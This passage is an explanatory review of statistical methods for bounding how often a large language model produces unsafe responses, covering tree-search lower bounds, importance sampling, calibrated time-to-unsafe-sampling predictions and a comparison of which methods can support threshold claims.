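*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a search that produces a lower bound on one prompt's failure rate, and the bound holds with certainty. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its possible responses form a branching tree. The search expands the branches that combine high probability with signs of harm in the model's internal activations. When a partial response already counts as harmful, the search adds its probability to the lower bound and stops expanding that branch.

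Suppose the search finds three separate harmful branches with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in 10 million. The failure rate must then be at least 3.5 in 10 million, even if the search chose its branches poorly. This bound has no sampling error, but it assumes that the grader is right and that a harmful beginning makes the whole response harmful.

A lower bound above the threshold refutes a claim that the rate is below it, but a lower bound under the threshold does not support the claim, because unexplored branches may contain much more harm. In the paper's experiments, the highest lower bound was about 1.3 in a million, for a request about robbing a bank. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit from the same amount of computation was 10%. These results refute a claim of "below one in a million" for that prompt, but leave a claim of "below 0.1%" undecided.

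In principle, the search could also give an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of harmless responses, since the failure rate cannot exceed the probability that remains. For a bound of 0.1%, the harmless responses would have to make up 99.9% of the probability. This is impractical for long responses because, even if each of 128 tokens had a probability of 90%, the whole response would have a probability of only about one in 700,000.

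Importance sampling has a similar asymmetry. Missed failures can only make its estimate too low on average. Because the estimate is never negative, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true rate. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, however uneven the weights. No multiple of the estimate gives a corresponding upper bound, since the estimate can be zero when the true rate is not.

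### How many responses before an unsafe one?

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many responses a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. Their method gives a number L for each new prompt. The goal is for the first unsafe response to be the Lth or later for 90% of prompts.

Davidov and colleagues first train a predictor on prompts with many sampled responses. They then check on a separate set of prompts how often its predictions are too optimistic, and adjust the predictions. For many prompts, sampling stops before any unsafe response appears. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt statistical methods from that field. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B with about 30 million responses to 99,442 prompts, coverage stayed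 close to 90%. An automatic classifier labeled which responses were toxic.

The guarantee is an average over prompts from the same distribution. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a chosen subgroup, such as the prompts with the highest predicted numbers. The guarantee also gives only a weak bound on the failure rate. Suppose 10% of prompts always produce an unsafe response and the others never do. Predicting 1,000 safe responses for every prompt would then have about 90% coverage, even though 10% of the model's responses are unsafe.

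More generally, if L is at least 2 for every prompt, 90% coverage implies only that the first response is unsafe at most 10% of the time. A claim of "below 0.1%" would need coverage above 99.9%. The theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance in the calibration, which is at least 3.2 percentage points with 20,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence. That is far too large to support such a claim.

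### Which methods can support a threshold claim?

| Method | Rate or quantity | Access needed | Valid upper bound on the failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Rate for one prompt | Model weights | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Average rate over a set of prompts | Queries only | Approximate if failures appear; exact binomial limit for independent direct trials if none do |
| Parulekar and Liu | Rate over a distribution of inputs | Internal activations | No |
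| Eshra and colleagues | Rate over an artificial distribution of prompts | Queries only | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Rate for one prompt | Ability to continue partial responses; internal activations for the best version | No |
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (tree search) | Lower bound for one prompt | Token probabilities and internal activations | No |
| Davidov and colleagues | Responses before an unsafe one, averaged over a distribution of prompts | Queries and an automatic grader | Only a loose one |

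A developer has the best chance of justifying a cap on the weights by changing only the mix of prompts, because each prompt's weight is then known before the test. Suppose one risky category makes up 1% of the population, and the developer argues that severe failures occur nowhere else. Testing only that category gives each prompt a weight of 0.01, so 3,000 clean trials bound the overall failure rate at 0.001%. If a regulator doubts the argument and wants the same bound for the other 99% of prompts, the developer needs about 300,000 clean trials on those prompts.
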